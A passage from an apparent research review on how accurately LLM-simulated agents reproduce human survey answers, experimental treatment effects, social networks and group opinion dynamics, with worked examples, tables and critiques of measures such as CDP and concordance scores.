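The wrong profiles produced nearly as many of the known differences as the right ones, as long as the researchers grouped the answers by the label in the prompt. For example, people with incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 points more likely to own stocks or funds outside retirement accounts than people with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000. Agents whose prompts gave these incomes differed by 51 points. When the researchers grouped the same answers by the respondents' real incomes, the difference was 2 points.

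This weakens a common test of simulated surveys, which checks whether agents reproduce known differences between groups, such as rich and poor people. Agents can reproduce those differences from the income label alone, without reflecting anything else about the people they represent.

Although the models followed the label, the median model produced differences only about a fifth as large as the human ones in both surveys. A conventional statistical model, trained on other respondents' answers and given the same information, recovered 74 per cent of the human difference in the Pew survey and 55 per cent in the other. The prompts therefore contained useful information that most of the language models didn't use.

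In the Pew survey, the size of the differences ranged from 1 per cent of the human figure for the smaller Qwen2.5 model to 85 per cent for the larger Gemma 4. GPT-6.1 Terra, which the researchers tested separately, reached 64 per cent. Larger models generally reproduced more of the differences.

The models reproduced human differences in attitudes less well than differences in circumstances such as savings. The human differences in attitudes were smaller, but that does not fully explain the gap. Among human differences of at least 20 points, the median model reproduced 92 per cent of those in circumstances and 34 per cent of those in attitudes.

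Some differences between simulated groups were the reverse of those between real ones. Among real people, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income. In seven of the eleven models, simulated atheists said this more often than simulated Catholics.

### From a country name to a detailed persona

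*Cultural Divergence Preservation* varied how much the prompt contained about a person from a given country, and introduced a measure of the same name, CDP. For each question, the method averages the countries' answer distributions, giving each country equal weight. This average is the centroid. It then calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each country's distribution and the centroid, and averages the results over all countries and questions. Finally,

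CDP = average divergence among agents / average divergence among people.

At 100 per cent, the countries differ as much in the simulation as in reality. Lower values indicate flattening and higher values exaggeration.

The percentages are easy to misread because this divergence grows roughly with the square of the differences. If 60 per cent of people favour a policy in one country and 40 per cent in another, while the figures among agents are 70 and 30 per cent, the gap is twice as large among agents, but CDP is about 415 per cent.

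Four open models each simulated 300 respondents per country with each of three kinds of prompt. The simulated respondents answered six questions from the World Values Survey for six countries and a 50-item personality test for three countries. The table gives the range across all models and both surveys, then one model's results on the World Values Survey.

| Prompt | CDP, all models and surveys | CDP, Qwen3.5-27B | Distance from human answers, Qwen3.5-27B |
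|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 184–501% | 439% | 0.247 |
| One-line persona expanded into a profile | 44–99% | 61% | 0.123 |
| Detailed list of traits | 14–59% | 27% | 0.085 |

The detailed personas flattened national variation the most in all eight combinations of model and survey. Yet in six of them, their answers also had the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human answers within each country, so a researcher choosing a prompt by that measure would often pick the one that lost the most national variation.

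The country-only prompt described "an average human being" who was born and lives in the country. Every agent from a country had the same prompt, so their answers could differ only through randomness in the model. Narrow distributions overlap less than wide ones with the same averages, so too little variation within countries raises CDP even if the gaps between national averages are correct. Some of the 184 to 501 per cent may therefore reflect too little variation among the simulated Kenyans, for example, rather than an exaggerated idea of Kenya.

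The flattening may also have a cause outside the models. The program drew the detailed personas' religion, politics, income and other traits from a fixed list, regardless of country. If simulated Kenyans and Germans are equally likely to be religious, any real differences between them that depend on religion are lost before the model answers. The study acknowledges that this may explain part of the flattening, so its results don't show that detailed personas with realistic traits would flatten the differences between countries.

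CDP also measures only the size of the differences. If agents reversed the positions of two countries, it could remain at 100 per cent.

### When agents exaggerate a cue and when they flatten differences

The strongest causal evidence of exaggeration comes from the Amsterdam experiment. Removing the love and hate lists eliminated the excess in party ratings, and also removing party identity brought the network closer to real networks. Both cues related directly to what the researchers measured. The country-only prompt provides weaker evidence because it causes compression.

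The disclosure audit's results don't necessarily conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, who found that group membership explained too much of the variation among agents. Chen's US profiles included party and political views, whereas none of the 15 facts in the audit's profiles was political, so the audit can't show whether models exaggerate party differences. The two studies also measure different things, since η² can be high without a wide gap between groups.

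The answer format probably matters as well. The audit mostly used the probabilities the models gave each option. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 55 per cent for one group and 45 per cent for another. The difference grows from 10 points to 100 if each agent gives the more likely answer. *Necessary for What?* notes that drawing single answers may enlarge the small differences it found, but did not test this. Chen's prompt that asked for probabilities also produced positive stereotyping scores, so the format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

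The amount of detail in a prompt doesn't predict the direction of the error. The users' bios and tweets made most of Nudo's agents more partisan, differences between countries were too small among agents with detailed but randomly assigned traits, and interviews with real people reduced most distortions in Park's twins. One reading is that details strengthen a cue when they repeat it, as 30 election tweets do, and weaken a group difference when they are unrelated to the group. Details from the actual person can correct a stereotype if they are relevant to the question. This is an inference across studies with different models and tasks, and not all the evidence clearly supports it. A single irrelevant line about soccer did not weaken the effect of politics, and *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that removing demographic and personality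 information had no consistent effect on how well agents reproduced changes of opinion.

Another inference is that models do best where the label closely predicts a group's answers, as income predicts stock ownership. Attitudes vary widely within every group, so labels predict them less well. The audit's results fit this idea, but its split between circumstances and attitudes was exploratory. A direct test would measure how much of the variation in people's answers to each question the profile explains, and check whether the agents' errors depend on that amount.

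## Human experiments rerun with agents

Many researchers want to know how people react to a treatment such as a warning label, a higher price or an argument. To test whether agents react the same way, they give agents the materials from an experiment already run on people. Some agents get the control version and others the treatment version. The difference between the two groups' average answers is the agents' treatment effect, which the researchers compare with the human one.

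Agents can give answers close to people's and still get the effect of an experiment wrong. Suppose an article raises people's support for a tax from 50 to 53 on a scale from 0 to 100. Agents whose support rises from 60 to 63 are 10 points too high with and without the article, but they get the effect right. If their support instead rises from 50 to 60, their answers are closer to the human ones, but the effect is more than three times the human effect.

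### Seventy American experiments

The best-known favourable result comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024). The study used 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative US samples, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. GPT-4 received the survey questions, the messages that real participants had read, and descriptions of hypothetical Americans. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

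The correlation between predicted and actual effects is 0.91 after adjusting for measurement error, so the predictions explain about 83 per cent of the variation in effects (0.91 squared). That is still impressive, but it is lower than the 91 per cent that Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*.

The version published in *Nature* in 2026 also reports results for 15 megastudies, large experiments that each test many treatments at once. Correlations were lower for the megastudies, but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. GPT-4 also overestimated the effects. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, writes in a commentary that the model's predictions were about twice the size of the real effects.

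### Right order, wrong size

Effects measured in agents can correlate highly with those measured in humans and still be much too large. In this invented example, four messages raise people's support for a policy, and each effect is twice as large in agents.

| Message | Effect on people | Effect on agents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 point | 2 points |
| B | 2 points | 4 points |
| C | 3 points | 6 points |
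| D | 5 points | 10 points |

The correlation is 1, so anyone who wants the strongest message will correctly choose D. But the average error is 2.75 points, the same as if someone had predicted that no message would work. If a campaign is worth its cost only when it moves opinion by at least 4 points, the agents' results favor B, C and D, but only D is worth paying for.

Halving the predictions would fix this example, but a researcher needs human data to know what to divide by, and the correction works only if every treatment's effect is inflated by about the same factor. Inflation can also be much greater than twofold. The median effect among Park and colleagues' best prompted twins was almost five times the human one, although the correlation across the five experiments was 0.92.

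### Inflated effects in replications

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) reran 156 experiments from psychology and management journals with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. The models replicated 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects and 46 to 63 per cent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. The models did worse on studies involving race, gender or ethics. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects*, the correlation between human and simulated effect sizes was only about 0.5.

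Jessica Hullman, the lead author of that paper, complained in a 2025 blog post that such replications can count an effect as reproduced when it has the right direction, however different its size. The sizes were very different here. Cui and colleagues measured effects with Fisher's Z, which converts a correlation r between treatment and outcome into

Z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

The models' values were two to three times the human ones, so a human correlation of 0.20 would correspond to a simulated correlation of roughly 0.38 to 0.54.

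Part of this inflation could arise because agents' answers vary less than people's. Measures like Fisher's Z compare the treatment effect with the spread of the answers, so they rise when the spread falls. If a treatment moves both people and agents by 0.3 points, and the standard deviation is 1.5 among people but 0.5 among agents, the standardised effect is 0.2 for people and 0.6 for agents, even though both responded equally.

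Compression may also help explain why the models produced a significant effect 68 to 83 per cent of the time when the original experiment had found none. Cui and colleagues point out that the models' data may be less noisy. A difference of 0.1 points between two groups of 100 is not statistically significant if the standard deviation is 1.5, but it is if the standard deviation is 0.3. Some of the original studies may also have been too small to detect a real effect, so not all of these results are necessarily false positives. But a researcher who used agents to check whether a treatment works would very often get a positive result.

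*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reports more outright failures. Liu, Shang and colleagues rebuilt 12 well-known studies and scored only the 45 hypotheses that later human research had supported. They tested ten models, each with four kinds of prompt, from no persona to a full life story. Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Among the simulated effects in the right direction, 54 per cent were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect, and overestimates were more common than underestimates.

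One effect that agents failed to reproduce is the classic framing effect, in which people prefer a sure option when the question describes gains and a gamble when it describes losses. Agents often chose the sure option both times. In another study, students thought their peers were more comfortable with campus drinking than they were themselves. The gap was 1.71 points among people and typically 0.63 among agents, so agents can shrink an effect as well as inflate it.

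For effect sizes, Liu and colleagues use a concordance score that penalises wrong sizes as well as a wrong order. It is

1 − MSE / V,

where MSE is the average squared difference between the human and simulated effects, and V is what that average would be if the two sets were unrelated. A perfect match scores 1. The four messages above would score 0.47, despite their perfect correlation. The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.292.

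However, the original experiments are a questionable standard for effect size, and comparing agents with them can hide some exaggeration. The 1981 framing study reported a standardised effect of 1.05, while one later meta-analysis, using a slightly different measure, put the effect at 0.31. Judged against the original, agents that matched the later figure would appear to show less than half the human effect, while agents that matched the original figure might be exaggerating the effect threefold.

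How much agents exaggerate an effect also depends heavily on the model. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) compared language models with 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines, shown either alone or with a credibility label from an AI. The label accounted for about 0.3 per cent of the variation in people's ratings, after setting aside the variation due to politics. The figure was 0.2 per cent for GPT-5.2, 0.1 per cent for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 16.8 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Because these are squared measures, Llama's standardised effect was roughly eight times the human one.

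People rated headlines from their own political side about half a point higher than headlines from the other side. GPT-5.2 reproduced 86 per cent of that gap and Gemma 36 per cent, while the same Llama model reproduced none of it. A single model can thus exaggerate the effect of a treatment and understate a difference between groups in the same experiment.

### Realistic answers, inaccurate effects

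Nobody knows a treatment's real effect before the experiment is run, so researchers often check whether the agents' answers look realistic instead. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether that check works. They used a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries and 11 treatments, such as writing to one's future self or reading about the scientific consensus. Three small models answered for each participant.

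The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24.3 to 26.1 points out of 100, slightly more than the 23.0 and 23.7 points for two regressions fitted to human answers to the same questions. Their estimates of treatment effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' error of 4.3 to 4.4. Fitting to human answers gave the regressions an advantage, but the similar errors on individual answers still did not reveal the larger gap on treatment effects.

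Li and Ji chose prompts by how realistic the models' answers were, using only the control group, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. Showing the models answers from similar people gave the most realistic individual answers but increased the error in treatment effects in eight of nine cases. For climate action, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that had the models reason from values to beliefs to behaviour reduced the error in eight of nine cases, but the realism check would not have reliably selected it.

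Although the reasoning prompt was better in other respects, it further exaggerated the link between believing in climate change and acting on it. The correlation was only 0.11 among people, but 0.39 among GPT-4o mini's agents with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt. The model seems to base agents' actions on their beliefs, which makes them much more consistent than real people.

### Changing one detail changes others

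When a shop randomly raises the price of a drink, the change doesn't affect who its customers are. But a simulated customer is defined only by the prompt, so the model has to fill in any details the prompt leaves out, and it may fill them in differently at each price.

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) took 40 supermarket products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price, and had GPT-4o mini fill in missing details. When the product's price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, and a later expiry date. These are sensible guesses about real shops, but an experiment on price is supposed to hold these details constant.

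Gui and Toubia then compared the model with about 1,000 Americans who said whether they would buy each product at a random price. People were less willing to buy as the price rose. The simulated customers became more willing at first and then less, even when the researchers excluded the price of zero. They may have avoided very low prices because such prices can suggest that a product is about to expire, but the comparison doesn't establish this.

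Adding the missing details to the prompt may lead the model to give them too much weight. When the prompt stated a competitor's price, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost the same or less and refused it otherwise, whereas real shoppers often don't check the competitor's price.

The same thing may happen to the treatment itself. An experimental prompt is short, and the sentence that the researcher varies is often the only unusual thing in it. A model could treat that sentence as the point of the question, while a real participant might skim it or be distracted, and this would inflate treatment effects. This is only a proposal, since Gui and Toubia studied added background details, not the treatment sentence. Researchers could test it by placing the same sentence among several equally striking but irrelevant ones and checking whether the effect shrinks more for agents than for people.

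Unspecified details and an overweighted treatment can distort an agent's response in opposite directions. An agent that takes a high price as a sign of high prices everywhere should react less to it than a person would. Together, the two errors could exaggerate the response, shrink it or, as with the supermarket products, produce a curve of the wrong shape.

Gui and Toubia's remedy was to tell the model about the experiment, including that the price was random and the range it was drawn from. This reduced the error for every GPT model they tested, by between 1 and more than 60 per cent. But the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting customers' behaviour, so some of the improvement may come from dropping the role-play.

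Fine-tuning helped more than the new prompt. The new prompt reduced GPT-4o mini's average error in the probability of a purchase from 0.53 to 0.40. Training the model on human answers about other groups of products, with the new prompt in both training and testing, reduced the error to 0.11. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on a larger dataset of 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. For studies outside the training data, their best model's predictions were 36 per cent closer to human answer distributions. However, Li and Ji's results show that closer distributions don't necessarily mean more accurate estimates of effects.

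### Experiments the model has read about

Psychology's famous experiments appear in textbooks, articles and many web pages. A model trained on these can output the expected result without simulating anyone. The replication then looks successful but gives no evidence of how people would respond to a new treatment. Familiarity may explain why Peng's twins followed the default only in the classic organ-donation scenario.

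Memorisation can't explain all of the agents' success, because in the 70 US experiments the correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted by the end of GPT-4's training data. Training on descriptions of an experiment also doesn't ensure that agents will reproduce its results. The 12 studies that Liu and colleagues rebuilt include some of the most famous in psychology, yet the agents missed half of the effects. A model may be able to describe the framing effect but not show it when prompted to choose.

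### Changing minds with Reddit comments

Many social simulations depend on agents that read each other's messages and change their opinions. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, released in July 2026, tested that step. In the study, 391 people in the UK rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale from −2 to 2, read three comments from a Reddit debating forum, and rated their agreement again. They did this for three topics: universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. The researchers randomly chose whether each person saw a statement for or against, and whether the comments were mostly in favour, mostly opposed or neutral.

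Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated each participant. The prompt contained the same comments and the person's real starting stance, familiarity with the topic, demographics, and scores on a short personality test.

When given the real starting stances, five of the six models did not end up significantly more positive or more negative than the people they simulated. When the models had to predict the starting stances from the rest of the profile, all six failed, predicting too few strong opinions. Their final stances were then significantly off as well.

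The researchers also removed parts of the persona for three of the models. The table shows the average human final stance minus the average simulated one.

| Information in the persona | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.055 | 0.118 | 0.011 |
| No demographics | 0.083 | 0.112 | −0.003 |
| No personality scores | 0.060 | 0.117 | 0.055 |
| Neither | 0.073 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

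The demographic and personality details made no consistent difference, probably because these traits hardly predicted how the human participants changed their minds.

An average difference near zero is a lenient test because errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5 mini had the smallest average difference, but it was typically off by 0.82 points for an individual, a larger error than four of the other models had. A useful baseline would be a program that repeats each person's first answer. Its error would equal the average size of the human changes, and comparing the agents with it would show how much of their accuracy came from being given the starting stance.

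None of the six models reproduced the distribution of people's final stances, and most gave too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones. People often kept their opinion but sometimes changed it a lot, whereas agents changed theirs more often and by less. The agents were no better than chance at predicting which comments a person would find convincing, although people disagreed so much about this that there was little to predict.

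Everyone read comments, so the study has no untreated group, and some of the human changes may be people answering slightly differently the second time. The parts of the study that were randomized give a cleaner comparison, and the agents did worse there. The researchers also looked at each set of comments separately and found differences between agents and people that had cancelled out in the total.

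The agents especially exaggerated the effect of the statement's wording. On basic income, people's support fell by 0.43 points if they had seen the statement in favour and 0.36 if they had seen the one against, a difference of 0.07. For Gemini 3 Flash, the falls were 0.54 and 0.05, a difference of 0.49. For Claude Opus 4.6, the difference was 0.37. The wording had too large an effect on these agents even though their starting stances were correct.

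In a simulated debate with several rounds, only the first round can start from real opinions. After that, each agent starts from the model's output from the previous round. The study uses the term "simulation drift" for the risk that opinions become less realistic with every round, but it tested only one round, so it couldn't measure how fast this happens.

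## Simulations in which agents interact in groups and networks

In most of the comparisons described so far, each agent answered alone. When agents read each other's messages or choose whom to follow, one agent's output becomes part of another's prompt, and errors can spread. They can grow from round to round, cancel out or turn into different errors.

The few comparisons with people give little sign that agents' errors cancel out in groups. Agents that choose their own contacts separate by party more than people do, while agents that discuss a topic with assigned partners agree too readily. This evidence is thin because, among the group simulations described below, only DEBATE matched each simulated group with real people who had held the same discussion.

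### How feedback can enlarge a small error

An invented example shows how an error can grow. Suppose that in each round of an online discussion, the share of people's replies that are partisan is 20 per cent plus half of the previous round's share. If the share starts at 40 per cent, it stays there. If the agents' rule has 25 per cent in place of 20, their share rises from 40 per cent to 45, then 47.5, then 48.75, and settles at 50, so the excess grows from 5 points to 10.

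More generally, if agents add an excess e in every round and both people and agents pass on a fraction b of the previous round's share, the excess settles at

e / (1 − b),

as long as b lies between −1 and 1. If b is negative, so that partisan replies calm the next round down, interaction shrinks the error. With b at −0.5, the 5 points become 3.3.

The error grows much faster if agents also react to each other more strongly than people do. As an illustration, if the agents passed on 80 per cent of the previous round's share, every reply would be partisan by the sixth round. A researcher therefore needs to know how strongly each reply depends on the ones before it, as well as whether single replies are accurate.

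### Realistic networks with too few cross-party ties

Homophily is the tendency of people to form ties with others like themselves. *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily* (Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models reproduce the strength of this tendency accurately. The study gave six models the same 50 personas, drawn to resemble the US population, each with a gender, age, race, religion and political party.

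The study used three methods to build friendship networks with a language model. With the "global" method, the model listed all the friendships at once. With the "local" method, it played one persona at a time and picked friends from a list of the others. The "sequential" method worked like the local one, but also gave the model information about the friendships formed so far. The main results come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which built 30 networks with each method.

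The local and sequential networks looked much like eight real friendship networks, among groups such as physicians, students and prisoners. They had about the right density of ties, and friends of the same person were friends with each other about as often as in real life. The sequential networks also had close to the right number of very popular people. On a distance measure from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.330 from the real networks, compared with 0.499 for the best conventional network formula. However, they showed compression at the level of whole networks, because they varied less from one to the next than the real networks did.

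The simulated networks were less realistic in how often ties crossed party lines. Chang and colleagues measured this by dividing the share of cross-party ties by the share expected if party made no difference. In an evenly divided group of 50, about 51 per cent of ties would be cross-party by chance. Applying the ratio for real Twitter users would lower that to 27 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for the sequential method and 9 per cent for the local method.

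| Measure | Local | Sequential | Real networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-party ties, relative to chance | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.53 (Twitter) |
| Same-party ties, relative to chance | 1.85 | 1.69 | 1.40 (Twitter) |
| Isolation: how much more conservative the contacts of conservatives are than those of liberals | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.40 (Twitter), 0.15–0.39 (offline) |
| Polarisation: 0 if contacts are evenly split, 1 if all are on one side | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.33–0.42 (Twitter) |

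The other five models exaggerated political homophily even more. GPT-4o and the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 produced no cross-party friendships, so their networks split in two.

Political homophily remained the strongest kind even after Chang and colleagues shuffled the demographics so that party no longer correlated with race or religion, so party was its direct cause. When they had the model give a reason for each friendship, 86.7 per cent of the reasons mentioned politics and 43.0 per cent mentioned religion, the next most common.

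A model given only five facts about a person may well put too much weight on party, so the researchers had the model add interests to each persona. This didn't help, because the interests were political stereotypes too. The model listed "social justice" as an interest for 62.5 per cent of the Democrats and 0.2 per cent of the Republicans. Interests taken from real people would be a fairer test.

The eight friendship networks contained no information about party, so Chang and colleagues took the political benchmarks from other studies, mostly of Twitter. The Twitter users in the first two rows all followed politicians and were probably more partisan than average, so the generated networks could exceed ordinary people's political homophily by more than the table suggests. Homophily by race and religion seemed too weak in the generated networks, so a single network can exaggerate one division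 and understate others.

James He, Felix Wallis and colleagues (2024) report more favourable evidence in *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, published in the *British Journal of Psychology*. They studied an artificial online society of 33,299 chatbots and found that bots using the same language formed communities over time. Among the 17,746 bots that mostly used English, communities formed around similar content. The researchers conclude that chatbots can mimic both individual and collective human behaviour.

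This is good evidence that homophily can emerge among agents, and at a scale far beyond 50 personas. It doesn't conflict with Chang's results, since people are homophilous too. To find out whether the chatbots' homophily was as strong as people's, researchers would need a human network with the same choice of contacts. (James He works at a company called Artificial Societies.)

### Discussions that end in too much agreement

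Early studies of opinion change among agents mostly found that the agents moved towards agreement. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (2023), Chuang, Goyal and colleagues found that agents drifted towards a consensus that matched the science, which makes them poor models of people who resist the consensus on climate change. Opinions split into camps only after the researchers prompted the agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. According to *Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024), a 2024 study by Taubenfeld and colleagues found that agents in simulated political debates drifted towards common ground. OASIS, a 2024 simulator of Twitter and Reddit, can run with up to a million agents. Michailidis and colleagues cite it as a demonstration of herding, in which agents adopt the opinions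 they see around them.

Those studies used models that developers have long since replaced. The best later test is *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which provides a human baseline for whole discussions. The researchers put 2,788 Americans into 697 groups of four and gave each group one of 107 statements to discuss, such as "Euthanasia can be justified."

Each person first rated the statement privately from 1 to 6 and explained the rating. They then spent one round with each of the other three people, in which both wrote a short public post and chatted for four minutes. At the end, everyone rated the statement privately again. Because the format fixed who met whom, the researchers know exactly what each participant had read before writing each message.

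The agents were digital twins built from much less information than twins based on interviews or hundreds of answers. Each received one participant's demographics, first private rating, explanation and first post. In the main test, the four twins then held the rest of the discussion among themselves. The study tested seven models, and prompted agents converged more strongly than people did.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on groups held out of training. It shows how much the standard deviation of opinions within a group changed over the discussion, so a more negative number means more convergence.

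| Group members | Public posts | Private opinions |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Prompted agents | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Fine-tuned agents | −0.11 | −0.06 |

The private opinions are stronger evidence than the public posts, where the difference between agents and people is smaller than the ±0.17 that the paper attaches to the human figure. In private, prompted agents' opinions converged more than three times as much as people's. People with extreme views often kept them, while agents moved towards the middle. Fine-tuning on human discussions removed the excess convergence and left the agents slightly too resistant to change in private. It also improved two other small models, including on topics they hadn't seen in training.

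Chuang and colleagues link the excess agreement to how agents respond to their first partner. Both people and agents tended to move towards the partner's view, but the agents moved too far. One participant began and ended the discussion convinced that the mainstream news was biased, whereas the prompted agent announced "a change of heart" and went from 1 to 6 on the scale.

In an easier test, agents had the real discussion up to that point and only had to write the next message. Errors were consistently larger when the agents had to build on their own messages. This is the most direct evidence here that errors accumulate. But some of the difference is probably because the real discussion also contains the participant's own later posts, which help the model predict what that person will think next.

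Sessions lasted about half an hour and involved anonymous strangers, so the results don't show what would happen among friends over several months.

### Persuasion or the model's own opinion

When agents come to agree, they may be drifting towards the answer the model would give without any discussion, even though they appear to have persuaded each other.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates these explanations with a control condition. When agents disagree on a question, each one reconsiders its answer in three conditions: alone, after seeing other agents' positions, and after seeing those positions with reasons. To take invented figures, suppose 30 per cent of agents change their answer after seeing the others' positions, but 20 per cent change it when reconsidering alone. Only 10 percentage points of the change would then be due to the others. Without this control, researchers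 would count all 30 per cent as social influence.

Other tests suggest that the model's own leaning matters a great deal. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), agents started with different evidence and positions, yet the majority view after discussion generally matched the model's direct answer in 65 to 76 per cent of cases. This doesn't prove drift, since the same good arguments could have led to both answers. But *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) fitted several formulas for opinion change to agents' behaviour and found that adding a fixed bias for each model and topic improved the predictions most. Llama 3.1 followed its own bias almost entirely, while Qwen3 was the model most influenced by its neighbours.

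*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) gives particularly clear evidence that something other than agents' starting opinions influences where a group ends up. In some model families, confidence in the correct answer moved outside the range of starting values. If agents only averaged their views, a group that started between 40 and 60 per cent confidence in an answer could never end at 80.

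These results also help explain why agents can seem too divided in one simulation and too agreeable in another. On the Amsterdam team's platform, agents choose whom to follow but their personas are fixed, so the network can become too divided and persuasion can't reduce the division. DEBATE's agents can change their minds but not their partners, so they may converge too much and have no way to separate into camps. A visible party label may also encourage division, while conversation encourages politeness. Showing DEBATE's agents their partners' party, or letting them choose partners, would test these explanations, ideally with human groups in the same conditions.

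### Agents that start like people but develop differently

Economic games provide another kind of human baseline, because decades of experiments have recorded how people's choices change over repeated rounds. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) used this evidence to build a test called SILICA. Twelve open models, small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, played in five settings over 9,115 runs.

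In the public goods game, four players each receive 20 points per round and decide how much to put into a shared pot. Every point contributed returns 0.4 points to each of the four, so the group gains but the contributor loses. People typically start by giving about half, then give less and less. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players face a similar conflict between individual and shared gain. In the naming game, 24 players meet in random pairs and try to pick the same name from a list of ten. The other settings involve bargaining and a number-guessing game.

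| Measure | People | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods, first round | 50% contributed | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods, tenth round | 15% contributed | 0 of 11 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 20–50% of choices | 0 of 12 |
| Average offer when splitting a sum that the other player can refuse | 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Average gift when the other player can't refuse | 28% | 0 of 12 |
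| Group settles on one name | Always | 10 of 12 |
| Committed minority needed to change the name | 21–25% of the group | 0 of 7 |

The public goods game shows most clearly that the agents matched people only at the start. People's contributions fell during the game, whereas the agents' contributions rose in seven models, stayed the same in three and fell in one. That model, Qwen3-32B, started far too low, at 15 per cent, so no model reproduced both the human starting level and the decline. Contributions from a simple rule-based player that cooperates when others do fell from 48 to 7 per cent, much closer to the human pattern.

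Even the match in the first round may be partly a coincidence, because a model that contributes half by default will match people whenever they happen to start there. Three of the eight successful models contributed half on average in that round, and one of them, Qwen3-14B, also did so in the last round. In the study of interview-based twins, a model given no information about the person also contributed exactly half.

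Human groups contribute more when players can punish each other by spending 1 point to take 3 from another player. In four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could test, this option lowered final contributions, in one case by 53 per cent of the points available. The models that spent most on punishment had the largest falls. A researcher who used one of these four models to test whether a group needs sanctions would get the direction of the effect wrong.

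Bin Tareaf also changed the rules so that reproducing the famous result no longer earned the most points. In one version of the bargaining game, a player who refused an offer received 40 points, so it made sense to refuse anything lower. Only one of the twelve models, a version of DeepSeek's R1 trained for reasoning, set its limit correctly. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. Its limit was close to the one usually reported for people, about a third, which suggests that the model was reproducing a known result instead of responding to the new rules.

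The same model did something similar in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where cooperation always had the higher payoff. It cooperated for nine rounds, then defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. People often defect at the end of the ordinary game, but in this version the model gained nothing by defecting.

SILICA compares agents with published averages, mostly from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel, rather than with matched groups. Its models are also far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and its only reasoning model did best on the altered bargaining game. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a leading model would play.

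### Artefacts of wording and software

A simulation's outcome can also depend on details unrelated to social behaviour. In SILICA, listing the two possible actions in reverse order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Phi-3 groups agreed on a name 90 per cent of the time when the persona was written as a sentence, but never did when it was presented as a table. Such extreme cases were unusual. Changes that only rearranged the same information had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes to the content, such as a more selfish persona.

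The software produced a misleading result in the naming game. In six models, groups agreed on a name as early as the test could detect. In the five whose full records survived, all of the first 20 pairs matched, always on the first name in the list. This happened because all the agents had the list in the same order, and the program filled in the first name whenever it couldn't read a reply. The matches made it look as if the models had memorised the experiment.

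Bin Tareaf then gave each agent the list of names in its own random order and changed the fallback to a random name. The five models needed 75 to 129 meetings to agree instead of 50, which revealed negotiation that the shared list order had hidden. They still agreed far faster than a standard rule-based simulation, which took a median of 2,076 meetings, so a shared preference for certain names explains part of the speed.

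Ju and colleagues found similar problems in simulated opinion change. They had 20 Llama 2 agents discuss free markets and planned economies, then compared each new opinion with the prediction of the Hegselmann–Krause model rather than with human data. In this model, each person moves to the average opinion of those contacts whose views are already close enough to their own.

When every agent was connected to every other, agents ended up on the wrong side of the question in 11.8 per cent of updates with the original prompts. A small change of wording raised this to 44.0 per cent. The original prompt told the model to choose 1 if a post supported one side and −1 otherwise, while the new one asked whether the answer was 1 or −1. In sparser networks, the same change added between 3 and 14 percentage points.

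The altered prompt only converted an agent's written opinion into a number, so these errors may come from measuring the opinions rather than from how agents influence each other. Measurement errors are still a serious problem for a simulation that passes the number on to the next round. Ju and colleagues reset the opinions to the formula's values at every step, so their figures exclude any build-up of errors.

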